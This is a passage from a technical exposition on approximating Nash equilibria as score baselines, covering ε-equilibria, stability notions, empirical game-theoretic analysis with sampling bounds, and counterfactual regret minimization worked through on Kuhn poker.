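In any single game with a finite payoff table, a small enough ε forces the strategies close to an exact equilibrium, but the required ε may be extremely small. Etessami and Yannakakis prove this with a four-player game that has only one equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the first player uses two particular strategies with probabilities proportional to t and 2t, where t is the result of squaring ½ repeatedly. Ten squarings give 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is less than 10⁻³⁰⁸. The fourth player gets a payoff of 1 for matching the first player's choice, so in equilibrium the fourth player always picks the more probable of the two strategies. Always picking the other one lowers the fourth player's expected payoff by less than t. The resulting profile has almost no regret, even though the fourth player always uses a strategy that is never used in equilibrium.

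The payoffs in this example hardly change, so a score based on them would be accurate. But suppose the first player also receives a bonus of 1 whenever the fourth player picks the wrong strategy. The first player can't influence the bonus, so nobody's incentives change and the equilibrium stays the same. The first player's computed payoff is now too high by 1, even though the regret is still below 10⁻³⁰⁸.

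An evaluator might instead ask for a solver that guarantees closeness to an exact equilibrium. With three or more players, Etessami and Yannakakis show that this is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given whole number. That problem had been open since the 1970s and still had no known polynomial-time method when they wrote. The result applies even if the game has a unique equilibrium and the evaluator needs only one probability, to within any fixed error below ½. Finding an ε-equilibrium is easier, though it can also be hard. Etessami, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium*, call an ε-equilibrium "a bad proxy for Nash equilibrium" in games where the two can be far apart.

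For two-player games, Etessami and Yannakakis prove that the number of digits needed to write down a sufficiently small ε grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table and the precision required. In the prisoner's dilemma, the critical ε is the difference between two payoffs, 3.05 − 3 = 0.05.

### Approximation-stable games

Awasthi and colleagues define a class of two-player games in which a small ε does imply closeness to a Nash equilibrium. A game is (ε, Δ)-approximation stable if it has a Nash equilibrium such that every ε-equilibrium lies within distance Δ of it. To measure distance, they find the share of probability each player would have to move to turn one strategy into the other, and take the larger share. With payoffs between 0 and 1, moving a share Δ of one player's probability changes either player's expected payoff by at most Δ. Both players' strategies may differ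 from the Nash equilibrium, so an ε-equilibrium baseline from a stable game gives each player's equilibrium payoff to within 2Δ.

Some familiar games are stable with a Δ not much larger than ε. In matching pennies, Δ is only slightly above ε, and in rock-paper-scissors it is 4ε for any ε up to 1/6. Awasthi and colleagues also show that Δ can't be smaller than ε if the game has an equilibrium in which a player leaves a strategy unused. In the prisoner's dilemma above, Δ is about 0.052 at ε = 0.049 but jumps to 1, the largest possible distance, at ε = 0.05.

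The definition requires all the ε-equilibria to lie near a single equilibrium. This excludes Bach or Stravinsky, whose equilibria are far apart. An evaluator also has to establish that a game is stable before relying on the guarantee. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2017) provides an algorithm that calculates the stability of constant-sum games, but in those games ε already limits the payoff error.

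### Well-supported equilibria

An ordinary ε-equilibrium limits a player's average loss, so a player can still use a bad strategy occasionally. A well-supported ε-equilibrium is stricter because it requires every strategy played with positive probability to earn within ε of the player's best response.

The choice between an ordinary and a well-supported ε-equilibrium can make a large difference when an action slightly lowers one player's payoff but greatly raises another's. Suppose each of two players can help the other, which lowers the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raises the other's by 2. At the only Nash equilibrium nobody helps and both get 0, while the best outcome gives each player 1.9. If each player helps half the time, each has a regret of 0.05 and a payoff of 0.95. This ordinary 0.05-equilibrium would put the baseline halfway between 0 and 1.9, and two agents who never help would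 score −1 instead of 0. A well-supported 0.05-equilibrium gives the correct baseline because it rules out helping, which always lowers the helper's payoff by 0.1.

A solver can turn an ordinary approximate equilibrium into a well-supported one, but the ordinary one must have a much smaller regret. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports a polynomial-time method for two-player games that turns an ε²/8-equilibrium into a well-supported ε-equilibrium. With payoffs between 0 and 1, obtaining a well-supported 0.05-equilibrium this way requires an initial regret of about 0.0003.

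Requiring a well-supported equilibrium doesn't solve the problem in the prisoner's dilemma. At mutual cooperation, each player uses only one strategy, and its payoff is 0.05 below that of the best response, so the profile is also a well-supported 0.05-equilibrium. The helping game has the same problem if helping lowers the helper's payoff by only 0.05.

*Simple approximate equilibria in games with many players* (2017) examines strategies whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/k. If k stays fixed as the number of players grows, then in some games every well-supported approximate equilibrium of this kind is far from the exact one. Some players always choose one strategy in the exact equilibrium and the opposite strategy in all the approximate ones. A solver that rounds probabilities to a coarse grid could therefore miss the true equilibrium, whatever search method it used.

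### When the payoffs themselves are uncertain

Balcan and Braverman study a form of stability that is useful when a baseline's payoffs are estimated. A two-player game is (ε, Δ)-perturbation stable if, whenever each payoff changes by at most ε, every equilibrium of the changed game is within Δ of some equilibrium of the original. An evaluator who knows that a game is stable in this sense can solve the estimated game exactly and know that the resulting strategies are close to a true equilibrium.

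They prove that this condition is equivalent to requiring every well-supported 2ε-equilibrium to be within Δ of an exact equilibrium. The factor of 2 arises because one strategy's payoff may be too high by ε while a rival strategy's is too low by ε. In the prisoner's dilemma, errors of 0.025 are enough to make both 3 and 3.05 appear as 3.025. Mutual cooperation then becomes an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, and a solver could return it with a regret of zero. (The next section derives limits on regret from errors in estimated payoffs.)

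Unlike the definition of Awasthi and colleagues, perturbation stability allows a game to have several equilibria. The preprint *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2018) gives an example in which two players either stay home, which pays ½, or go to one of several meeting places, which pays 1 if the other player is there and 0 otherwise. For any ε below 1/6, every well-supported ε-equilibrium is within 2ε of an exact equilibrium. But both players staying home and both going to the same place are exact equilibria, and the first pays each player ½ while the second pays 1. Stability therefore ensures that the solver's output is close to an exact equilibrium, but it doesn't determine which one becomes the baseline.

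### ε relative to the headroom

An evaluator has to compare ε with the headroom to judge how much it matters for a score. Multiplying every payoff by 100 also multiplies ε by 100, although the game and the scores stay the same. Theorists avoid this ambiguity by rescaling payoffs to run from 0 to 1, but the full range of payoffs can be much wider than the headroom. Suppose that in a driving game a collision gives each player −100, the equilibrium gives 8 and the best outcome gives 10. An ε of 0.01 on the rescaled game is then 1.1 in the original payoffs, which is more than half of the headroom of 2.

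In a two-player zero-sum game, ε divided by the headroom is roughly the largest possible error in a score of 0. In other games this ratio can be badly misleading. For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, it is only 2.5 per cent (0.05 divided by a headroom of 2 per player), yet using mutual cooperation as the baseline leaves no range to score on.

Price competition produces a less extreme version of the problem, even when the equilibrium is unique. If all the computed prices are slightly too high, the baseline profit rises in direct proportion to the price error, as in the previous section, but each seller's regret grows only with the square of that error. The demand formula for Lee's four-seller market gives these figures:

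| All four prices too high by | Regret (ε) | ε as a share of headroom | Nash profit too high by | Fall in a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.000007 | 0.006% | 0.0012 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.0007 | 0.6% | 0.012 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.0029 | 2.4% | 0.024 | 0.25 |

Reducing the score error tenfold therefore requires an ε about a hundred times smaller. A tolerance of 0.001 is only about 1% of a Nash profit of 0.0815, but it would still allow a baseline that lowers a score of 0 by about 0.13. Keeping that error to 0.01 would require a tolerance about 140 times smaller.

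## Building the game from simulations: empirical game-theoretic analysis

When payoffs are available only from a simulator, the analyst estimates a payoff table from simulation runs and uses its equilibrium as the baseline. The table is called an empirical game, and the approach is called empirical game-theoretic analysis. Each strategy in the table is usually a complete policy, such as a pricing rule or a trained neural network, rather than a single action.

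### The procedure

The analyst works through a loop:

1. Choose a few strategies for each player.
2. Run the simulator many times on combinations of those strategies (profiles).
3. Average each player's payoffs over the runs and enter the averages in a table.
4. Solve the table for an equilibrium.
5. Search for a strategy outside the table that would earn a player more against the others' equilibrium strategies.
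6. If the search finds one, add it and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Every step involves a choice that can add error to the baseline:

| Step | Choice | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies | Which policies to include | Missing strategies |
| Simulation | Which profiles to run, and how often | Payoff error |
| Table | Whether to predict payoffs for profiles without runs | More payoff error, from wrong predictions |
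| Solution | Solver, tolerance and starting point | Solver residual, equilibrium selection |
| Search | How hard to look for better strategies | Missing strategies that the search overlooks |
| Stopping | The smallest gain that justifies another round | Regret up to that gain |

Wellman and colleagues point out that the simulator may only approximate the situation under study. This matters when an analyst draws conclusions about a real market, but less for a normalized score, because the agents under test usually act in the same simulator that produced the baseline.

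The two-seller market with demand 2.5 − p + 0.4r, whose true Nash price is 1.5625, shows how the loop works. Suppose an analyst can only simulate this market, but runs enough simulations to make payoff error negligible. The first table contains prices of 2.08 and 2.50. Each later round adds the best price against the current equilibrium, to the nearest hundredth.

| Round | Prices in the table | Equilibrium price | Revenue per seller | Gain from the best price outside the table | Baseline too high by (share of headroom) |
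|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08, 2.50 | 2.08 | 2.604 | 0.171 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.67 added | 1.67 | 2.502 | 0.007 | 37% |
| 3 | 1.58 added | 1.58 | 2.452 | 0.0002 | 7% |
| 4 | 1.57 added | 1.57 | 2.446 | 0.00002 | 3% |

The first equilibrium is the price that maximizes joint revenue, because the table contains no lower price that a seller could use to undercut it. An analyst who stopped there would set the zero point at full collusion. After the second round, a seller could gain only 0.3 per cent by changing its price, yet the baseline is still too high by more than a third of the headroom. Regret shrinks with the square of the price error, as in the previous section, so a stopping rule based on the remaining gain must be very strict.

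A formula gives the best price in this market, but in a complex simulator analysts write new strategies by hand or train them. Policy-space response oracles, a widely used version of the loop, use reinforcement learning to train each new policy as a best response to the current equilibrium.

The table grows quickly. Two players with 21 strategies each have 441 profiles, and four players with 10 strategies each have 10,000. If the players are interchangeable, only the number of players using each strategy matters, which reduces the 10,000 profiles to 715.

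### Why payoff error at most doubles

Suppose every payoff in the table is within τ of its true value. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, prove that an exact equilibrium of the estimated table then has a regret of at most 2τ in the true game over the same strategies. Take any player and any alternative strategy in the table, and hold the other players' equilibrium strategies fixed:

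1. The alternative's true payoff is at most its estimated payoff plus τ. This holds even if the others use mixed strategies, because a weighted average of errors can't exceed the largest error.
2. The alternative's estimated payoff is at most the estimated payoff of the player's equilibrium strategy, because the profile is an equilibrium of the estimated table.
3. The estimated payoff of the equilibrium strategy is at most its true payoff plus τ.
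4. Switching to the alternative therefore gains at most 2τ.

If the solver stops with some regret left in the estimated table, step 2 adds that regret to the 2τ bound.

The bound can't be lowered in general. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma with a small temptation, payoff errors of 0.025 could make mutual cooperation an exact equilibrium of the estimated table, even though its true regret is 0.05, exactly 2τ.

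Conversely, *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) shows that every equilibrium of the true game is a 2τ-equilibrium of the estimated table. An analyst who found all the table's 2τ-equilibria and widened the range of their payoffs by τ at each end would have an interval that contains every true equilibrium payoff. This interval may be too wide to be useful. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would run from about 1, the payoff for mutual defection, to about 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

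The highest joint payoff is easier to estimate than the baseline, which in the two-sided score of Sinishaw and colleagues is the lowest joint payoff at any equilibrium. If each player's estimated payoffs are within τ of their true values, the highest total in the table differs from the true highest total by at most τ times the number of players. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) proves similar guarantees for several measures of collective welfare. No such guarantee exists for the baseline. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that the worst equilibrium of an estimated game can be arbitrarily better or worse than the worst equilibrium of the true one, because small payoff errors can create or remove equilibria.

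### How many runs the bound requires

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent runs is likely to be from the true mean, using only the range of possible payoffs. To keep all K payoffs in a table within τ with probability 1 − δ, it requires

n = R² ln(2K/δ) / (2τ²)

runs per profile, where R is the range of payoffs in a single run. The 2 inside the logarithm is there because each average can be too high or too low.

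For two players with 21 strategies each, K is 2 × 441 = 882. With payoffs between 0 and 1, τ = 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence:

n = ln(2 × 882 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 10.47 / 0.0002 ≈ 52,000

| Payoff error (τ) | Guaranteed regret (2τ) | Runs per profile | Runs for all 441 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 520 | 230,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 2,100 | 920,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 52,000 | 23 million |

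At one second per run, the last row would take a single machine about nine months. (The formula printed by Tuyls and colleagues lacks the 2 inside the logarithm and gives about 48,800 runs per profile.)

The number of runs needed per profile depends little on the size of the table. Ten times as many payoffs would require only 22 per cent more runs per profile. The number depends mostly on τ relative to the range of payoffs. If the headroom is a fifth of the range, an error of 1 per cent of the range is 5 per cent of the headroom, and reducing it to 1 per cent of the headroom takes 25 times as many runs. Even a tiny table can therefore need many runs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if single-run payoffs vary between 0 and 3.05, an analyst needs about 43,000 runs per cell to be 95 per cent confident that mutual cooperation won't appear as an exact equilibrium.

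Published data sets are often much smaller than this. Tuyls and colleagues applied their bound to three versions of the Go program AlphaGo, using between 63 and 133 games for each pairing. Taking the chance of winning as the payoff, they could conclude with a probability of at least 0.78 that always choosing the strongest version was a 0.30-equilibrium. Even if that guarantee holds, another version could win 80 per cent of its games against the supposed equilibrium choice.

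The runs for different profiles don't have to be independent. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues give the example of a game in which the weather affects everyone's payoffs. An analyst can draw one set of weather conditions and use it for every profile, as long as the draws are independent of each other.

### Ways to reduce the number of runs

Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst about noise, as if every run could land at either end of the range. Variance-aware bounds need fewer runs when payoffs vary less. Cousins and colleagues derive one version for a known variance and another for a variance estimated from the same runs. Their formulas give these upper limits on the runs per profile in the 21 × 21 example with τ = 0.01:

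| Bound | Standard deviation 0.5 (the maximum) | Standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Variance known | 53,000 | 2,800 |
| Variance estimated | 60,000 | 7,600 |

With moderate noise, estimating the variance cuts the amount of simulation needed by a factor of seven. In the worst case it increases that amount by about 15 per cent, so an analyst who doesn't know the noise level in advance risks little by estimating the variance.

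Rademacher bounds are another way to bound the error in many payoff estimates at once. The analyst gives each run a random plus or minus sign, recalculates every average with those signs, and takes the largest absolute value. Since the signs are random, the signed averages should be close to zero, and the largest one indicates how far noise alone can push an average in this table. The bound on payoff error is twice that largest value plus 3R√(ln(1/δ)/2n). It doesn't depend directly on the number of payoffs, and it is tighter when payoffs rise and fall together, as in the weather example.

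The added term makes Rademacher bounds unsuitable for small tables. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues calculate that these bounds can be tighter than Hoeffding's inequality only if the table has more than 1/(2δ⁸) payoffs, which is 50 million at 90 per cent confidence and about 13 billion at 95 per cent. For the 882 payoffs in the example, the added term alone would require about 135,000 runs per profile.

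Progressive sampling saves runs by checking the estimates at intervals and dropping profiles that need no more simulation. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues drop profiles that can't be pure equilibria or, if mixed equilibria matter, strategies that are clearly worse than an alternative whatever the other players do. Cousins and colleagues instead drop a payoff once its estimate is accurate enough. Each check is another chance for a misleading result, so repeated checks raise the number of runs needed in the worst case. If the analyst checks after every 10 per cent increase in sample size, the worst-case number of runs for a payoff in the example rises by about half.

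The number of samples saved depends on the game. In tests by Areyan Viqueira and colleagues, progressive sampling gave tighter bounds than a fixed sample of the same total size for games with 324 or 1,024 payoffs, but slightly looser bounds for some games with 8 or 24, which had few payoffs to drop. Cousins and colleagues found large savings when most payoffs were much less noisy than the noisiest ones, and small savings when nearly all were about as noisy as those.

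### Counting only the errors that matter

All these methods aim to limit the largest error in the table, but an error in a profile that nobody would play may be harmless. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) derives bounds that weight each error by how often the opponent plays the strategy it affects. The paper's method deliberately leaves some payoffs inaccurate, so a bound based on the largest error would be almost uninformative.

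For one player in a two-player game, let p be the player's own equilibrium mix and q the opponent's. Let Δ be the table of errors in the player's payoffs (estimate minus truth), and E the same table without the signs. The error that matters for the player's strategy i is (Δq)ᵢ, the average of its errors weighted by the opponent's probabilities. Replacing each true payoff by its estimate minus its error gives

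true gain from switching to i = estimated gain − (Δq)ᵢ + p·Δq

The estimated gain is at most the solver residual. Regret beyond that can come from only two sources: an alternative that looks worse than it is, or an equilibrium strategy that looks better than it is. Lanier and colleagues obtain four bounds on the regret that remains after subtracting the solver residual, from tightest to loosest:

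- Signed: maxᵢ (−Δq)ᵢ + p·Δq
- Two-term: maxᵢ (Eq)ᵢ + p·Eq
- Support-weighted: 2 maxᵢ (Eq)ᵢ
- Standard: 2τ

Suppose a player always uses strategy X and could switch to Y, while the opponent plays A with probability 0.8, B with probability 0.2 and never C. The errors in the player's estimated payoffs are:

| | A (0.8) | B (0.2) | C (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.30 |
| Y | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.10 |

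The weighted error is +0.004 for X and −0.022 for Y, so the signed bound is 0.022 + 0.004 = 0.026. Weighting the absolute errors instead gives 0.012 for X and 0.026 for Y. The two-term bound is their sum, 0.038, and the support-weighted bound is twice the larger, 0.052. The standard bound is at least 0.60 because of the large error against C, which the opponent never plays.

Lanier and colleagues compared the bounds with actual regret in 240 runs on three 21 × 21 games with known payoffs. In two of the games, each strategy has a hidden quality that determines its payoffs. The third is Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide soldiers among battlefields. The signed bound plus the solver residual overestimated regret by a median factor of 2.3, and the standard bound by a median factor of 11.4.

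Every bound held in all 240 runs once the solver residual was included. Without it, the signed bound failed in three Blotto runs, each time by less than the residual. The solver was fictitious play, where each player repeatedly responds to the opponent's average past play. It left an average regret of 0.008 on Blotto, and increasing the iterations from 400 to 20,000 didn't eliminate the residual. An analyst can always calculate the residual because it depends only on the estimated table.

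However, an analyst can compute the four bounds only in a test game with known payoffs, because each bound depends on the actual errors.

### Which profiles need simulating

A player's regret depends only on how each of its strategies performs against the strategies that the opponent actually plays. For two players with n₁ and n₂ strategies, of which s₁ and s₂ have positive probability at the equilibrium, the number of profiles that affect either player's regret is

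B* = n₁s₂ + n₂s₁ − s₁s₂

The last term removes the profiles that the first two count twice. With 21 strategies each and supports of size 2, B* is 42 + 42 − 4 = 80 of the 441 profiles. In the Blotto game the supports have 12 strategies each, so B* is 360 and skipping the other profiles saves little simulation. Once an analyst has simulated these B* profiles, predictions for the rest can be completely wrong without affecting the regret of the equilibrium found.

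Wrong predictions can still affect which equilibrium the solver finds, as Lanier and colleagues acknowledge. In the previous section's game with a single meeting place, staying home yields ½ and meeting yields 1. If the analyst hasn't simulated the meeting and a model predicts that it yields 0.4, staying home looks like the only equilibrium. Simulating the three profiles that B* requires confirms that staying home has no regret in the true game, but it doesn't reveal the better equilibrium, which is the fourth profile.

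The upper end of the score also needs to be estimated separately. In a prisoner's dilemma, checking whether mutual defection is an equilibrium requires simulating three of the four profiles. The fourth is mutual cooperation, the outcome that scores 1. An evaluator who simulates only the profiles needed to compute regret may therefore have a sound zero point but only a guess at the payoff that corresponds to a score of 1.

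The equilibrium's support isn't known in advance, so Lanier and colleagues estimate it as they run simulations. Their method, Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling, predicts the missing payoffs with a model trained on all earlier runs. It then simulates the profile with the highest product of estimated equilibrium weight and uncertainty. It picks a profile at random 15 per cent of the time, because two strategies can look identical to the model and still have very different payoffs.

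In the main test, each player's set grew from 3 to 14 strategies over twelve rounds. The table shows the final exploitability (the largest regret of either player) in the full 21 × 21 game, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Simulator runs | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
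| Random profiles | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Every profile | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

Minimum-regret-first search is an older method that explores around the profile with the lowest regret found so far. On the hidden-quality game, the new method matched full simulation with a third of the runs, and its small lead wasn't statistically significant. On Blotto, full simulation was clearly better, as expected from the large B*. The predictions accounted for 62 per cent of the improvement over random profiles, and the choice of profiles accounted for the other 38 per cent.

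### A certificate from the data

An analyst without the true payoffs needs a bound that uses only simulated ones. Lanier and colleagues construct such a certificate by assuming the best about every alternative. For each player:

1. Check that the data include runs for every profile that the equilibrium plays with positive probability.
2. Set the player's payoff in all unsimulated profiles to the maximum possible, so that no alternative looks worse than it is for lack of data.
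3. Find the highest payoff the player could get by switching, and subtract the estimated equilibrium payoff.
4. Add twice the margin of error of a simulated average, plus the solver residual.

The larger of the two players' results is an upper limit on exploitability, at the chosen confidence level. The margin of error accounts for the use of earlier results in choosing which profiles to simulate.

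The certificate held in all 48 test runs but was very loose, averaging about 0.94 on the two hidden-quality games and 0.52 on Blotto, while actual exploitability averaged between 0.017 and 0.062. With only four runs per profile, the statistical margin alone contributed 0.48. Most of the rest arose because the analysts had simulated the profiles relevant to the true equilibrium, but the solver's equilibrium sometimes used other strategies. Re-solving the table and simulating any newly relevant profiles, and repeating this until no new ones appear, removes this part of the looseness.

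More runs per profile reduce the margin. For a game with 80 relevant profiles and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the costs are:

| Certified exploitability | Runs per profile | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 1,280 |
| 0.10 | 101 | 8,080 |
| 0.05 | 408 | 32,640 |

By comparison, guaranteeing 0.05 over all 441 profiles with Hoeffding's inequality and the 2τ bound would take about 3.7 million runs. Simulating every profile 408 times would take about 180,000, so assuming a known noise level reduces the number of runs by a factor of 20, and skipping irrelevant profiles reduces it by a further factor of 5.5. An analyst who uses these figures for a noisier simulator will get a certificate that is too optimistic.

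### Strategies that were never in the table

None of these bounds applies to a strategy that the analyst never included. Step 1 of the 2τ proof starts from an alternative strategy's estimated payoff, and a missing strategy has none. The certificate's best-case assumption about unsimulated profiles covers only strategies already in the table. In the first round of the pricing example, payoff error and regret within the table are both zero, yet a seller could gain 0.171 by charging 1.67.

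When Lanier and colleagues simulated every profile but had only three strategies per player, exploitability in the full game averaged 0.111 on the hidden-quality game and 0.398 on Blotto. With 14 strategies it fell to 0.036 and 0.045, about the same as with all 21 (0.033 and 0.043). Missing strategies therefore caused most of the initial exploitability, and more runs on the original nine profiles would not have removed it.

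That comparison was possible because the full game had only 21 strategies per player. The paper also tests a simulator in which an attacker plants instructions in material that language-model agents read. In that test, the researchers measured exploitability against a fixed set of seven strategies per side, so a low figure doesn't rule out a better attack outside the set.

Adding strategies can only increase the regret of a given profile, since it gives players more ways to gain. The regret calculated from a table, apart from payoff error, is therefore a lower limit on regret in the whole game. Finding a profitable deviation proves that the profile isn't an equilibrium, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was too weak. (A later section covers learned best responses and bootstrap intervals for regret.)

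The search in step 5 can also miss cooperative strategies that are needed for scoring, because it adds strategies that benefit the player who switches to them, and cooperative strategies often don't. Suppose the analyst of the pricing market starts with a single price of 1.40. The loop adds 1.53, then 1.56, and stops there, very close to the true Nash price. But the highest joint revenue in that table is at the equilibrium itself, so the headroom appears to be zero and the score is undefined. To find the price of about 2.08 that scores 1, the analyst has to search separately for the strategies that maximize joint revenue.

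## Counterfactual regret minimization for games with hidden information

An empirical game contains only the strategies that the analyst wrote or trained. If a game's rules are fully known and the game is small enough for the solver, the solver can work on the game itself and consider every strategy. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which many poker solvers still build on. A CFR solver repeatedly plays the game against itself and shifts probability towards actions that would have given a higher payoff.

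In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the solver's strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium. It may not in other games, including those used to test collusion and cooperation.

### Game trees and information sets

Kuhn poker is small enough to show how the method works. Two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card from a three-card deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player checks or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player checks or bets one chip, and if they bet, the first player folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner therefore gains one or two chips.

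The game tree starts with the six possible deals and branches at every action. Players can't see each other's cards, so some points in the tree look identical to the player who has to act. An information set is a group of such points, and the player must choose each action with the same probability at all of them. For example, a first player with the jack can't tell whether the opponent has the queen or the king. Each player has six information sets, one for each card in each of two betting situations.

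At equilibrium the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. The second player has one equilibrium strategy, but the first player has a family of them, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) indexes by a bluffing probability α between 0 and 1/3. The first player makes an opening bet with probability α when holding the jack and 3α when holding the king.

### One iteration

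The solver starts with equal probabilities for all actions. In each iteration it does the following at every information set:

1. Calculate each action's counterfactual value. This is the expected payoff from taking the action and following the current strategies afterwards, multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to this information set if the player tried to reach it.
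2. Subtract the counterfactual value of the current strategy from that of each action. The difference is the action's regret for this iteration, and the solver adds it to a running total.
3. Set the next iteration's probabilities in proportion to the positive totals, or make them equal if no total is positive. This rule is called regret matching.
4. Add the current strategy to a running average, weighted by the probability that the player's own actions lead to this information set.

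In the first iteration, everyone chooses at random. If the first player has the jack, an opening bet wins 1 if the opponent folds and loses 2 if the opponent calls, for an average of −0.5. A check loses 1 if the opponent also checks. If the opponent bets, the first player folds or calls at random and loses 1.5 on average, so checking is worth −1.25 overall. The current strategy, an even mix of betting and checking, is worth −0.875. The first player gets the jack a third of the time, so the regrets are (−0.5 + 0.875) / 3 = 0.125 for betting and −0.125 for checking. The first player will therefore always bet with the jack in the second iteration.

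The second player's strategy has changed too. With a queen or a king, the second player now always calls a bet and bets after a check. So the first player now loses 2 by betting with the jack, but only 1 by checking and then folding.

| | Check | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff, iteration 1 | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| Regret, iteration 1 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| Expected payoff, iteration 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Regret, iteration 2 | 0.333 | 0 |
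| Total regret | 0.208 | 0.125 |
| Probability in iteration 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

The probability of betting was 0.5, 1 and 0.375 in the three iterations, which averages to 0.625. If the player with the jack checks, they may later have to decide whether to call. The average strategy for that decision weights each iteration by its probability of checking, which was 0.5, 0 and 0.625, so the second iteration doesn't count.

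### From average regret to an equilibrium

A player's average regret is the most that the player could have increased their average payoff per iteration by using one fixed strategy throughout. Zinkevich and colleagues use the result that, in a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regrets are at most ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium.

1. No fixed strategy would have earned the first player more than ū + ε on average. The best response to the second player's average strategy therefore earns at most ū + ε.
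2. By the same reasoning, no strategy of the second player can hold the first player's average strategy below ū − ε.
3. When the two average strategies meet, the first player gets at least ū − ε and could get at most ū + ε by switching. The gain is at most 2ε, and the same argument applies to the second player.

The two players' gains also add up to at most 2ε, so their mean is at most ε.

The proof does not cover the strategies from any single iteration, and these can be poor. In the second iteration of the example, the first player bets with every card and could gain 0.67 chips per hand by changing strategy. In the random starting profile, no player could gain more than 0.54. An evaluator who saves the solver's latest strategy instead of the average may therefore get a worse baseline than random play.

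Keeping an average of past strategies is easy in a table but awkward when a neural network represents the strategy. Some newer methods add a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy, which makes the latest strategy converge. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *NashPG* that the result is an equilibrium of the penalized game, and that players may still be able to exploit it in the original game. To remove this bias, they repeatedly reset the reference to the latest solution. The theoretical version of their method converges to a Nash equilibrium, but the practical version is not guaranteed to.

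### Why measured regret is better than the bound

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's average regret after T iterations is at most

Δ × |I| × √|A| / √T

where Δ is the range of the player's payoffs, |I| the number of the player's information sets, and |A| the largest number of actions at any of them. The bound comes from limiting the regret at each information set separately and adding up the limits.

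In Kuhn poker, payoffs run from −2 to 2, and each player has six information sets with two actions each. The numerator is 4 × 6 × √2 ≈ 33.9, so guaranteeing an average regret of 0.01 takes (33.9 / 0.01)², or about 11.5 million iterations. Guaranteeing a 0.01-equilibrium takes four times as many, because of the factor of 2 in the proof above.

Solvers usually need far fewer iterations than the bound requires. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact regret of CFR's strategies after 100 iterations in three small games. They report the mean of the two players' regrets, so the larger one may be up to twice the figure shown. The table lists their results alongside the number of iterations the bound requires.

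| Game | Information sets per player | Iterations required by the bound for 0.01 | Mean regret after 100 iterations | Mean regret of random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 6 | 11.5 million | 0.0082 | 0.458 |
| Leduc poker | 468 | 4.4 trillion | 0.0957 | 2.374 |
| Liar's dice, one die each | 12,288 | 72 trillion | 0.0224 | 0.781 |

In Kuhn poker, 100 iterations were enough for a result that the bound guarantees only after 11.5 million. Part of the gap arises because the bound assumes that play always reaches every information set. Each player is dealt a given card only a third of the time, and accounting for this reduces the guaranteed number of iterations to about 1.3 million. The rest of the gap arises because the bound must hold against any sequence of opposing strategies.

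The bound also overstates how quickly the required iterations increase with the size of the game. It implies that doubling the number of information sets quadruples the iterations needed, but in their poker experiments, Zinkevich and colleagues found that iterations grew only in proportion to the number of information sets.

Evaluators should measure regret directly whenever the game is small enough. In Kuhn poker a player has only 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies, so the economics survey found each best response by trying all of them.

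Measuring regret also reveals when a solver has stalled. The survey ran CFR, a faster variant called CFR+, and fictitious play for 2,000 iterations each. Fictitious play levelled off at a regret of 0.33, summed over the players, so one of them could still gain at least 0.165 per hand by changing strategy. The survey links the difference between fictitious play and CFR to CFR's weighting by the probability of reaching each information set. An evaluator who only checked that the results had stopped changing would have accepted the fictitious play strategies as a baseline.

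### Three or more players, or payoffs that aren't zero-sum

In games that are not two-player and zero-sum, CFR still drives each player's average regret towards zero, but the average strategies are no longer guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium, because the proof above requires one player's average payoff to be the negative of the other's. Low average regret then guarantees only that the joint record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy.

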